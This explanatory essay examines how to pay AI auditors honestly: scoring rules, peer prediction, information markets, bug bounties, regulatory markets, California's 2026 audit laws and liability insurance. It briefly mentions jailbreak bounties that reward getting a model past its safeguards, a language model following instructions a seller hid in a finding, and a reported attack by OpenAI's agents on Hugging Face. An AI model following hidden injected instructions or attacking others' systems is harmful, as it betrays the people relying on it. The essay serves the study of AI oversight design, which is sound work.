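A *deposit* deals with the problem of the firm's limited assets. The firm hands $40 million to a third party, who returns it after some years if nobody has found fault with the audit. If the firm could have earned five percentage points more elsewhere, the deposit costs it $2 million a year. That is more than the fee, and a small firm couldn't raise the $40 million at all. Deposits would therefore tend to leave the work to a few large firms, and buyers may not want that when auditors are already scarce.

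*Reputation* works like a deposit that a firm builds up over time. A firm that expects to earn $4 million a year indefinitely, and discounts future income at 10% a year, has $40 million to lose. But it loses this only if customers find out about the leniency, so the 5% applies here too. If developers choose the auditor, a reputation for leniency may even bring in business, and the history of credit ratings supports this worry. Reputation can also lead honest experts to give worse advice. Ely and Välimäki (2003) described an honest mechanic who avoids recommending a new engine when the car needs one, so as not to look like the dishonest mechanics who recommend new engines to everybody. An honest auditor might likewise find fault with a sound developer, so as not to look like the lenient firms that hand out clean reports.

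*Re-checks* raise *p*. Suppose a second team repeats one audit in four, chosen at random afterwards, and recognises a lenient audit 80% of the time. The chance of detection rises from 5% to 24%, and the necessary penalty falls from $40 million to about $8.3 million. If a repeat costs as much as the original, re-checks add an average of $375,000 to the cost of each audit. That looks like good value compared with the deposit, provided that Calder doesn't also choose and pay the second team.

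### Paying for forecasts

An auditor could also state a probability that something will go wrong, and receive a payment that depends on what then happens. A *scoring rule* turns the forecast and the outcome into a payment, and it is *proper* if an honest forecast earns the most on average. One proper rule pays

$100,000 × (1 − (*x* − *q*)²),

where *q* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the auditor believes the probability is *p*, the average of (*x* − *q*)² is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The auditor controls only the last term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. An auditor who believes there is a 20% chance of a break-in and reports 5% gives up $2,250 on average.

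A *prediction market* gets forecasts from trading. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the model plays a part in a major break-in this year. A price of 20 cents suggests that traders put the chance near 20%. Anyone with good reason to think the chance is higher can profit by buying, which moves the price up.

Both methods need someone to observe the event eventually, and both work badly when the event is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a $400,000 test would show whether a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.01%, which seem equally likely beforehand. A lazy tester can skip the test and report the average, 0.055%. Under the rule above, a careful tester would earn only two cents more on average, because the expected difference in pay depends on the square of the small gap between their forecasts. To repay the cost of the test, the $100,000 in the formula would have to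 be about $2 trillion.

A logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, needs a multiplier of only about $1.9 billion. But a tester who correctly reported a 1 in 10,000 risk would owe about $17 billion if the catastrophe then happened. No testing firm has that much money, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody alive to collect it.

A prediction market has further problems. Traders would learn from the same test whether a $1 contract is worth a tenth or a hundredth of a cent, and fees could easily exceed the difference. Someone able to cause the event could bet on it first. Also, if a rising price leads Calder to postpone its release, the catastrophe doesn't happen and the traders who recognized the danger lose their money.

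Payments can instead depend on an event that happens more often and sooner. For example, the auditor could forecast whether a second team will get past the model's safeguards within thirty days. The result is known within a month, and the second team often succeeds, so careful work earns a visible reward. However, no scoring rule can determine how well that result predicts the risk of a catastrophe.

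### Paying evaluators for agreement

*Peer prediction* pays people for reports by comparing them with other people's reports, so payment doesn't have to wait for any event. Suppose two evaluators examine the same AI systems, of which 10% are unsafe. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both report what they find, they match 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. If both skip the work and always say "safe", they match 100% of the time, so a bonus for matching pays them more for skipping the work.

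This problem is hard to avoid when payment depends on one system at a time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof for the case where two people give yes-or-no reports on a single task. In that case, any payment rule that makes honesty an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither person gains by changing strategy alone, also has an equilibrium in which the reports reveal nothing and the rule pays more.

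Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this by using several tasks. Their rule pays for agreement on the same task and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person makes each report. In the version that Shnayder and colleagues describe, two evaluators each earn 1 if their reports on a shared system match, and each lose 1 if the first evaluator's report on a second system matches the other's report on a third. The evaluators don't know beforehand which system will count for the bonus.

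Honest evaluators call a system unsafe 18% of the time (9% correctly and 9% by mistake). Two honest reports match with probability 0.82 when they cover the same system and 0.18² + 0.82², or about 0.705, when they cover different systems, so an honest evaluator earns 0.82 − 0.705 = 0.115 on average. If all evaluators always say "safe", each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

| What the two evaluators do | Match on the same system | Match on different systems | Average score |
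|---|---|---|---|
| Both work and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.705 | 0.115 |
| Both always say "safe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "safe" | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Both use one tool and make identical mistakes | 1 | 0.705 | 0.295 |
| Both go by an irrelevant feature that half the systems share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Evaluators in the last two rows earn more because they break the proof's assumption that only the truth about a system connects the two reports. Evaluators who share software, training data or a list of standard attacks fall somewhere between the first row and the fourth, so the rule would pay them to become more alike.

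Shared blind spots also discourage evaluators from looking for the flaws they miss. Suppose half of the unsafe systems have a hidden flaw, and both evaluators treat those systems exactly as they treat safe ones. Each then earns about 0.061. If one of them learns, at no cost, to find the hidden flaws 90% of the time, its earnings fall to about 0.058, because it now disagrees with its partner about those systems.

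The sums at stake are also large. If an evaluation costs $100,000, the bonus and the deduction must each be about $870,000 to make the work worthwhile, and an honest evaluator would owe that amount about one time in eight. The method also assumes, as Shnayder and colleagues state, that people care about what they report only because it affects their payment. An evaluator who could gain $2 million in future business by calling a system safe would need stakes of over $17 million, because the deterrence condition applies here too, with disagreement taking the place of detection.

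The multi-task approach also assumes that tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, according to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025). This assumption fits thousands of photographs better than a year's releases of AI models, which are few and often build on one another.

An alternative is to check some reports against the truth. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compare peer prediction with a simple rule that sometimes pays people for agreeing with a trusted evaluator and otherwise pays them whatever they report. They find that the simple rule gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms and uses the trusted evaluator less. Gao and colleagues have the better case for a few dozen expensive evaluations a year. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as wasteful at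 the necessary scale, but they were considering large crowds doing cheap tasks.

In the example, randomly checking whether reports are correct would reward diligent and lazy evaluators equally, because one who always says "safe" is right 90% of the time, as often as one who does the work. It would work better to slip in some systems with known flaws, which a diligent evaluator would catch 90% of the time and one who always says "safe" would never catch.

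### Letting a buyer look without keeping

Honest findings are also hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. If a tester tells the bank only that it has found "something serious" in Calder's model, the bank can't judge whether the finding is worth $50,000, but once the tester explains the flaw, the bank no longer needs to pay to learn about it.

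*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) builds on an earlier design, the Information Bazaar, in which software inspects findings on the buyer's behalf. The bank describes the decision it faces, and sellers respond with findings and prices. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads all the findings and decides which to buy. The bank sees only the findings the model buys. A person who had read them all could hardly promise to forget the rejected ones, but the bank can end the model's session and start a new one with no memory of them.

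One look isn't enough, though, because a finding can mislead without being false. In an example from the paper, a buyer first gives an event a 10% chance. One fact would raise this to 40%, and a second would then lower it to 20%. A seller who knows both does best by offering only the first, because a buyer who sees only that fact believes it has learned more. For the bank, the first fact might be that the model helped with an attack in the laboratory, and the second that the attack fails against any updated computer.

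Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let the inspecting model go back to the market for information about the offers, and let another model inspect those replies, down to a fixed depth. The final decision-maker also receives everything the models buy. The paper illustrates why with a choice between rice, boiled legumes and raw legumes, which are toxic. Boiling removes the toxins. If the models use that fact only to decide whether to buy the warning about toxins, and don't pass it on, the eater chooses rice when boiled legumes would have been better.

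They prove that, before the offers arrive, a buyer can expect to do at least as well under this procedure as under any other that bases decisions only on purchased information and the offers under inspection. The proof assumes a reasoner who updates probabilities correctly, but a real language model may misjudge a technical finding or follow instructions that a seller has hidden in it. Both sides also have to trust whoever runs the model not to keep a copy of the finding.

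The paper suggests product inspections by private laboratories as one use of the procedure, and a working server exists. But it also calls the procedure unsuitable when sellers must produce the information at great expense in response to a request, as is usually the case for a serious evaluation of Calder's model. A tester would have to spend $400,000 before knowing whether any buyer's software would accept the result. The free-riding problem also remains, because the bank can pass the finding on to others once it has bought it.

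The paper's separate method for training AI models has a weakness that would matter in disputes over evaluations. The method rewards each new piece of information by how much it improves the decision, judged in light of everything said later. Suppose a true claim costs little to make or to cast doubt on, but costs 100 to defend. Nobody would make the claim, because they would expect to lose the argument. Calder could similarly discourage a tester by raising objections that are easy to raise but take months of experiments to answer.

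### Selling proof of the procedure

An inspecting model can read a finding, but it can't see how the tester arrived at it. To show this, the tester could sell an *attestation*, a signed record that a named organisation carried out a stated procedure on a particular version of a model. For example, it might show that four people spent six weeks testing version 3.2 and made two thousand attempts to get past its refusals. Logs and signatures can support such a claim, and a third party can confirm it without repeating the work.

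This also gets around part of Arrow's paradox. The findings can be free to read while developers pay for the right to display the attestation. A rival who copies the report still can't claim that anyone tested its own model. But if buyers choose models by price and performance alone, and no insurer or government insists on seeing an attestation, developers have no reason to pay for one.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms, an attestation provides verifiability. It stops the tester from billing for two thousand attempts after making two hundred. A tester that earns the same margin on short and long tests also has no reason to recommend the wrong length. An attestation is therefore an improvement on a bare report, and probably one of the cheaper ones available.

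An attestation doesn't show that the procedure was any good. Two thousand attested attempts may be one attempt repeated with small changes in wording. Once customers start comparing the number of attempts, testers have a reason to pad it. Describing the attempts in detail would expose the padding, but would also help developers prepare for the next test. Someone also has to decide whose signature counts, which brings back the question of who certifies the auditor. In the deterrence example, attestations would raise the chance of catching a firm that skipped its interviews, but would do little to catch one that held them and asked easy questions.

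### Rewards for flaws that anyone can confirm

All these difficulties shrink when the finding can be demonstrated. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw of a stated kind. Someone who claims to have found a way past a model's safeguards can demonstrate it, and the developer can repeat the demonstration, so nobody has to know how hard the finder worked. The developer sets the price in advance, so the finder has an offer before revealing the flaw. The finder still has to trust the developer to pay, but less so if an independent judge holds the money.

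The reward also indicates how secure a system is, as the computer scientist Stuart Schechter argued in 2002. If a company offers $25,000 for a new flaw and nobody claims it, anyone who might look would probably have to spend more than $25,000 to find one. The company can raise the offer until someone claims it. The reward at that point is a rough measure of what it costs to break the system, and is closer to a market price for security than anything an audit provides.

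In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model past its safeguards on a range of forbidden questions. OpenAI raised the top award in its general security programme that year from $20,000 to $100,000. The two amounts can't be used to compare the companies' safety, because they are for finding different kinds of flaw and a company may pay more because it has more to lose.

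An unclaimed reward can be weak evidence that a system is secure. Suppose a skilled person would have to give up $15,000 of other income to spend a month looking for a flaw, with a 10% chance of finding it. The reward would have to reach $150,000 to make the attempt worthwhile, so an offer of $25,000 would attract no such person. But if the flaw were worth $10 million to a criminal group, the group could pay ten such people $150,000 in total and, if their chances were independent, have a 65% chance of finding it. The unclaimed $25,000 reward would give no assurance against such a group.

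The inference also holds only if enough capable people knew of the offer, were allowed to take part and had no better buyer. Some programmes admit only invited or vetted researchers, so a lack of claims is weaker evidence in those cases. A claimed reward is clearer evidence, because it shows that a flaw existed and that at least one person thought it worth looking for at that price.

A bounty pays only for flaws that somebody can demonstrate. It can't pay for a well-founded conclusion that a model is safe, or for finding out whether anyone at Calder read the test results before the release. Customers want these findings most from an audit, and for them the buyer still depends on penalties, re-checks and the auditor's reputation.

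## Licensed private regulators competing for developers' business

Penalties and re-checks need somebody to impose them. Calder's customers are too scattered to do it, and a government may not employ enough engineers who understand the models. A *regulatory market* divides the job between the government and licensed private regulators that developers must hire. (Sums and probabilities in the examples are still invented.)

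### How the scheme works

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed this for AI in a paper that first circulated in December 2019. Gillian Hadfield studies the design of legal systems, and Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI. They updated the proposal in a law journal six years later, as Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*. In outline, it has four steps:

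1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences. They have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer signs a contract with a licensed regulator and pays for its services. The regulator can write detailed requirements, monitor the developer and penalise violations.
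4. The government audits the regulators against the outcome, and can take away the licence of one that falls short.

Governments already use performance-based regulation, in which they set a required result and let companies decide how to achieve it. But the government has to check the results itself, and the companies have to invent the methods. A regulatory market gives both tasks to a third party that is paid to do them. The government still sets the goals, unlike in self-regulation, where an industry chooses its own.

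Clark and Hadfield use commercial drones as an example. A drone may rely on an AI model to interpret its camera images, and an attacker can mislead the model by making small changes to the scene, which is called an adversarial attack. If a government required one particular defence, attackers would soon switch to other methods. In a regulatory market, the government might instead set a limit of one crash per 100,000 flights. One regulator could attack its clients' drones every month and ground the types that fail. Another could collect flight data and use software to look for signs of interference. If the second regulator's clients make a million flights a year, they should have no more than about 10 crashes. If they have 30, the government knows within a year that the regulator isn't doing its job.

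The 2026 version keeps this structure but changes the argument for it. The earlier paper mostly argued that governments move slowly, have little to spend on new regulatory methods, and can't easily control a global industry. Hadfield and Clark now argue that governments have a technical deficit, because they struggle to turn legal requirements into engineering ones. Handing the job to industry standards bodies creates a democratic deficit, because many of the choices are about values. Engineers alone shouldn't decide, for instance, how much discrimination in hiring software is tolerable. Under their scheme, elected governments set that limit and private regulators work out how to measure and enforce it.

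The international part has also become more modest. The 2019 paper called for "global regulatory markets" that could coordinate across nations. In the 2026 version, a private regulator gets a separate licence from each jurisdiction where it works, and governments don't have to agree on anything. A country that wants unusual outcomes can have them, but may pay more because fewer regulators will cater to it. Hadfield and Clark also say that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance. Clark had moved to Anthropic by then, so he was working for a company the proposal would regulate when each version came out.

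### What competition is meant to discover

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete mainly because they think competition would encourage innovation in regulation. Private investors already pay for most work on AI. They compare the US National Science Foundation's 2017 budget, about $6 billion, with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company spent on research and development. Research into how to regulate, by contrast, happens mostly in the public sector. If developers had to buy regulation, investors would have a reason to fund better ways to regulate. One product Hadfield and Clark propose is a system that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how well the bank's AI performs.

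Suppose Calder can choose between two licensed regulators. The first charges $300,000 and requires manual checks that would cost Calder another $700,000. The second has automated the checks, so it charges $500,000 and takes up only $200,000 of Calder's staff time. Calder picks the second and saves $300,000 overall, despite the higher fee. Other regulators then have a reason to automate too, and the fee comes down as they do.

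If everything works, the market price is the cost of meeting the government's target by the best known method. Knowing that price can help the government set the target. If halving a risk would cost the industry $5 million instead of $500 million, the government may well decide to halve it. But the price doesn't measure what safety is worth, because developers pay it to meet a legal duty. A stricter target would raise the price, and neither price would show which target was right. Whoever sets the target still has to estimate the benefit to people outside the market.

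Suppose a third regulator offers to oversee Calder for $100,000. Its price may be low because it has found a cleverer method or because it has stopped checking. Calder saves money either way, and the government can tell which only by measuring the outcome.

### Paying regulators to look hard

In *Both Eyes Open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) studied how a government should reward private regulators so that they keep looking for unsafe conduct. They used evolutionary game theory, in which developers and regulators try strategies and copy those that earn more, rather than calculating a perfect one. Developers can build safely or cut corners to get ahead of rivals. Regulators can invest in detecting unsafe conduct or save the expense. The government chooses what to pay the regulators for.

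A simplified example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a vigilant regulator spends $200,000 more than a lax one and catches 80% of reckless developers, while the lax one catches 20%. The government can pay a flat $800,000 for each developer overseen, pay $800,000 only when the regulator catches a reckless developer, or pay $800,000 unless it discovers that the regulator missed reckless conduct. Assume the government discovers half of all misses. The table gives average earnings in thousands of dollars, with the vigilant regulator's first.

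| Payment | All developers are reckless | Developers are reckless only under a lax regulator | All developers are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 600 / 800 | 600 / 800 | 600 / 800 |
| Bounty for a catch | 440 / 160 | −200 / 160 | −200 / 0 |
| Paid unless it missed something | 520 / 480 | 600 / 480 | 600 / 800 |

Under a flat payment, lax regulators always earn more than vigilant ones. The bounty works well at first, when there are plenty of reckless developers to catch. But developers who learn which regulators check carefully will behave safely under those and recklessly under the rest. The vigilant regulators then catch nobody and lose money, while the lax ones still collect an occasional bounty. Eventually no vigilant regulators remain, and developers stop being cautious. Bova and colleagues warn that a government could easily choose a bounty without foreseeing this. They recommend what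 they call *vigilant incentives* (the bottom row), which pay a regulator unless it overlooks bad conduct, so a regulator whose clients all behave well still gets paid.

The recommendation leans heavily on the government's ability to discover misses. In the middle column, vigilance pays as long as the expected loss from laxity exceeds its cost. With *l* for the lax regulator's chance of a catch, *d* for the chance that the government discovers a miss, *g* for the payment and *c* for the cost of vigilance, the condition is

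(1 − *l*) × *d* × *g* > *c*.

With the figures above, *g* has to be more than $500,000. If the government discovered only one miss in twenty, *g* would have to be more than $5 million for each developer overseen.

The right-hand column shows another problem. Once every developer is reliably safe, a lax regulator has no unsafe systems to miss and earns more than a vigilant one. Regulators may then relax until some developer notices. The government could prevent this by planting flawed systems among the ones they examine, the same remedy as for evaluators who always say "safe". In both the model and the table, the government pays the regulators, whereas in Hadfield and Clark's market the developers do. Developers have no reason to offer vigilant incentives, so a government that wanted them would have to write them into the licence or collect the developers' fees and pay the regulators itself.

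### Protection from lawsuits as the reward for joining

Two later proposals drop the requirement that developers buy a private regulator's services. The first is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Dean Ball. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers who choose to take part. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. If Calder were certified and a customer used its model to hack into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have more trouble suing Calder.

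Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has promoted a similar design and calls the private bodies *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs. As Scholl summarises it in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets outcome-based standards and licenses the IVOs, and developers who opt in receive partial protection from some kinds of liability. An IVO can lose its licence if the outcomes aren't met. According to Scholl, Fathom left out the private regulator's power to impose penalties, which was part of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. An IVO that disapproves of a client's conduct can then only refuse certification, and it loses the client's fees if it does.

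An opt-in scheme is easier to pass than a mandate, and developers may accept stricter standards if they get something in return. But protection from lawsuits is worth most to the developers who expect the most lawsuits. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $1 million a year in damages and a careless one $20 million, and that certification costs $1.5 million a year and halves the damages. Certification would save the careful developer $500,000 in damages and the careless one $10 million, so only the careless one would apply. The scheme then depends on IVOs rejecting careless developers, even though they are willing to pay the most.

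If every certificate brings the same protection, Calder has a strong reason to buy one but no legal reason to choose a good certifier. A rule cancelling protection for all of an IVO's clients when the IVO lost its licence would help, because Calder would have to consider whether its certifier was likely to pass an inspection.

### What California enacted

California came close to adopting the liability version. Fathom sponsored the bill, Senate Bill 813, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The bill changed so much that descriptions of early drafts are a poor guide to the law. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show the legal benefit shrinking. At first, certification was an affirmative defence, so Calder could have answered a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an approved body had certified the model at the time. A later draft instead created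 a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that Calder took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version, which has neither, on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Calder can present its audit in court, and the other side can argue that the audit was superficial.

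That seems a better rule than the shield, because it makes a thorough audit worth more to Calder than a shallow one. But it gives Calder much less reason to buy an audit at all, and a report that lists unfixed problems might even help the person suing.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that does so chooses the assessor and may pay it "at reasonable market rates", but the IVO can't accept terms that make payment depend on its findings. The Government Operations Agency, a state body, decides who qualifies as an IVO. It must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the party under assessment. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs on grounds that include misleading reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that bear on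 its independence.

Of Hadfield and Clark's four steps, SB 813 includes little beyond the licence. The state doesn't set an outcome or require anyone to buy an IVO's services. The enacted law also defines a covered audit more narrowly than an earlier draft did. The draft referred to whether an AI system meets minimum safety, reliability or security requirements, while the enacted definition refers to the internal controls and processes a developer needs to comply with state law. Calder could therefore pass an audit of its procedures even if its model were dangerous. IVOs can still assess models, since the law defines IVOs by their skill in assessing risk, but a model assessment is easy to confuse with a covered audit.

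A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must create a public registry of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. Members of the public can report misconduct. Auditors that break the rules can lose their registration, and the state can refer their cases to the Attorney General. The digest mentions no duty on developers to buy an audit and no legal benefit for those who do.

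Revisions weakened AB 1405. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company can apply as soon as their part in it ends. The bill also has a general ban on auditing a company when a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, but it is hard to prove that an auditor privately hoped to be hired.

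Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than the law requires, and moves the registry from 2029 to December 2027. It also directs the agency to consult experts and report by mid-November on stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside large developers' laboratories and having an IVO verify the safety documents that these developers already file with the state.

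### What California's experts proposed in November 2026

Hadfield was one of the four outside experts behind the resulting recommendations, which came out on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces two of the parts that SB 813 lacks. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency.

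Baseline standards don't necessarily specify outcomes, though. A standard that required a company to test its shutdown procedure every month would be an ordinary prescriptive rule and would leave private regulators little to invent.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report also recommends that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to AI companies instead of letting the companies hire them. This would be a large departure from the original regulatory market, in which regulators compete to sell their services to developers. As a reason for the change, CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain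 good relationships" with developers so as to be invited back. The pressure can be financial even when the developer pays no fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI paid for.

Another recommendation is that the state add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and spend the proceeds on CalCompute, a public computing service. This looks like a mistake, because it would make thorough audits more expensive in a market where audits already aren't thorough enough. A 10% surcharge would add $30,000 to a $300,000 audit and $150,000 to a $1.5 million one. A levy on developers' revenue could raise the same sum without adding more to the price of a more thorough audit.

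None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly once he takes office. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, praised the report as "a detailed roadmap" for independent oversight. Fathom's bill began as an opt-in scheme with a legal reward, so the mandatory version goes well beyond it.

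### Would developers shop for a lenient regulator?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the approach rewards IVOs that do only the government's minimum. Developers want fast, cheap oversight. An IVO that does more than the minimum takes more of its clients' time and money, and they can leave for one that doesn't. He compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which also had government approval and took their fees from the businesses they rated.

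Customers may not push developers to choose strict regulators. Someone who buys a building wants it to survive a fire, so has reason to favour strict inspectors. But a company that buys access to an AI model bears only part of the harm the model could do, and Scholl suspects some buyers would see light oversight as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features.

He also doubts that the penalties would be large enough. He notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000, and that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. With a 5% chance of detection, as in the earlier deterrence example, that fine would deter only auditors who stood to gain less than about $37,000 from leniency.

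According to Scholl, Freedman supports IVOs because he wants to "insulate the facts" about AI systems from the "coercive choices" that belong to politics. The government would decide what level of risk is acceptable, and technical experts would determine whether a model meets it. Scholl fairly objects that vaccines have become political even though they are safe. A more serious problem is that a regulator whose client can leave has a commercial reason to distort the facts in the client's favor before any politician sees them, and separating facts from politics doesn't remove that incentive.

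Hadfield and Clark never expected competition for developers' business to produce safety by itself. In their scheme, the government has to regulate the regulators. It checks whether a regulator's clients achieve the required outcome, so a lenient regulator should lose its licence. Their 2019 paper discusses capture and collusion as risks that the design of the market should address. It includes the rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among its cautionary examples, and draws more hopeful lessons from private certification of medical devices and from approved regulators of British lawyers.

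This argument is convincing for drones. The difference between 10 crashes and 30 will show up within a year, so a lenient regulator can't attract clients for long. But the argument fails for the gravest risks from AI models. Suppose five major models come out each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe under good oversight and a 0.3% chance under lenient oversight. The expected wait for a catastrophe would be about 200 years under good oversight and 67 years under lenient oversight, which is too long for the government to license regulators on that evidence. Scholl's objection therefore still holds for rare outcomes, which are the ones that make people want AI regulators.

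A ban on payment by result, as in SB 813, stops a developer from buying a clean report, but an IVO could still be lenient in the hope of future business. The threat of losing its licence is a stronger deterrent. However, if only three IVOs can assess the most capable models, the state may hesitate to close one, as governments have hesitated to close accounting firms. Fines and temporary bans on new clients would be easier to impose.

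Having the state assign regulators deals with shopping most directly, because Calder then can't reward a lenient regulator with a contract. Scholl objects to a related idea, assigning assessors at random, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. He is right about purely random assignment, but regulators would still compete to find problems if the state gave more work to those that perform better. The state could plant flaws in some of the systems they examine, have a second team repeat some of their assessments, and base next year's assignments on the results. If four regulators share 20 assessments a year and earn $300,000 on each, one that raises its share from five to eight gains $900,000.

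Two problems remain. Regulators would not compete on price, so the state would have to set their fees or take bids. The state would also need people who can create flaws that a good regulator should find and a poor one would miss. This team would be smaller than one overseeing every developer directly, but it would need the same scarce skills, and governments' difficulty in finding those skills was the original reason for the proposal.

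## Insurance premiums, auctions and disclosure as ways to price safety

A private regulator that overlooks a danger can lose its licence, but it doesn't compensate the victims. An insurer does, up to the limit of its policy, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous a developer's models are and to charge accordingly. (Sums and probabilities in the worked examples are still invented.)

### What a premium measures

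Suppose Calder has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss that its policy covers. The insurer will pay out an average of $2.5 million a year. This is the *pure premium*, and insurers add to it for expenses, profit and the cost of keeping money ready for claims. If better containment during testing halves the chance of the loss, the pure premium falls by $1.25 million a year. If the containment costs less than that, Calder will pay for it without being ordered to.

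Premiums can also create demand for evaluations. Suppose half of all developers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 million loss, the other half have a 9 in 1,000 chance, and insurers can't tell them apart. All of them pay a pure premium of $2.5 million. If a $400,000 evaluation shows that Calder belongs to the safer half, its pure premium falls to $500,000. Insurers that use evaluations can then win the safer clients from insurers that don't. A developer that refuses testing will end up paying $4.5 million, because it is mostly the riskier developers that have a reason to refuse. The insurer should choose the tester, though, because it loses money if the result is wrong, while Calder loses money only if the result is unfavorable.

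The premium doesn't reflect any harm above the policy's limit. If the incident would do $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $50 million a year, and the premium leaves out $47.5 million of that. Halving the chance of the incident would then reduce expected harm by $25 million a year but lower Calder's premium by only $1.25 million. A rich developer that expected to pay the other $9.5 billion itself would still have enough reason to act. A developer worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so halving the chance is worth only $3.75 million to it, including the premium saving, and it would turn down a measure that costs $5 million.

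A liability insurer also pays only when the law would make its client pay. If victims could win just one case in four, the pure premium would fall to $625,000 and the saving from better containment to about $310,000. Weil and Arnold (2025) read a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy as suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause, and replied that insurance probably won't work without liability. By October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). If courts hold developers responsible, premiums will carry more information about risk.

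### The case for compulsory insurance

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the law should require developers to carry liability insurance, and that this would work better than letting them choose and pay an independent verification organization (IVO). Gabriel Weil is a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and his essay appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

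He shares Scholl's worry about lenient assessors and doubts that a government that lacks expertise could police them. An insurer that grades leniently has to pay the resulting claims. It can employ the same specialists as an IVO, or commission independent testers, who would answer to a client that loses money when they are wrong. Because the insurer is exposed for as long as the policy runs, it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer, and it can make continued cover conditional on fixing problems.

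Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt. Like Scholl, he doesn't expect AI customers to demand the same rigour. He sees car insurance as a closer model. American insurers fund an institute whose ratings cover how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians, who had no say in its purchase.

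In Weil's scheme, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers are solvent and treat clients properly. Developers would get no protection from lawsuits, unlike in the early drafts of California's IVO law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire IVOs. Weil suggests amending it to tie the IVOs' assessments to insurance.

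He doesn't claim that premiums would price every risk. He writes that when a catastrophe would cost more than the insurer owns, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also expects precautions against ordinary losses to reduce extreme ones, since weak containment can lead to both. That seems right for containment and model theft, but less convincing for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because insurers may have few small losses of that kind to learn from.

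### Thin data, shared models and cheap cover

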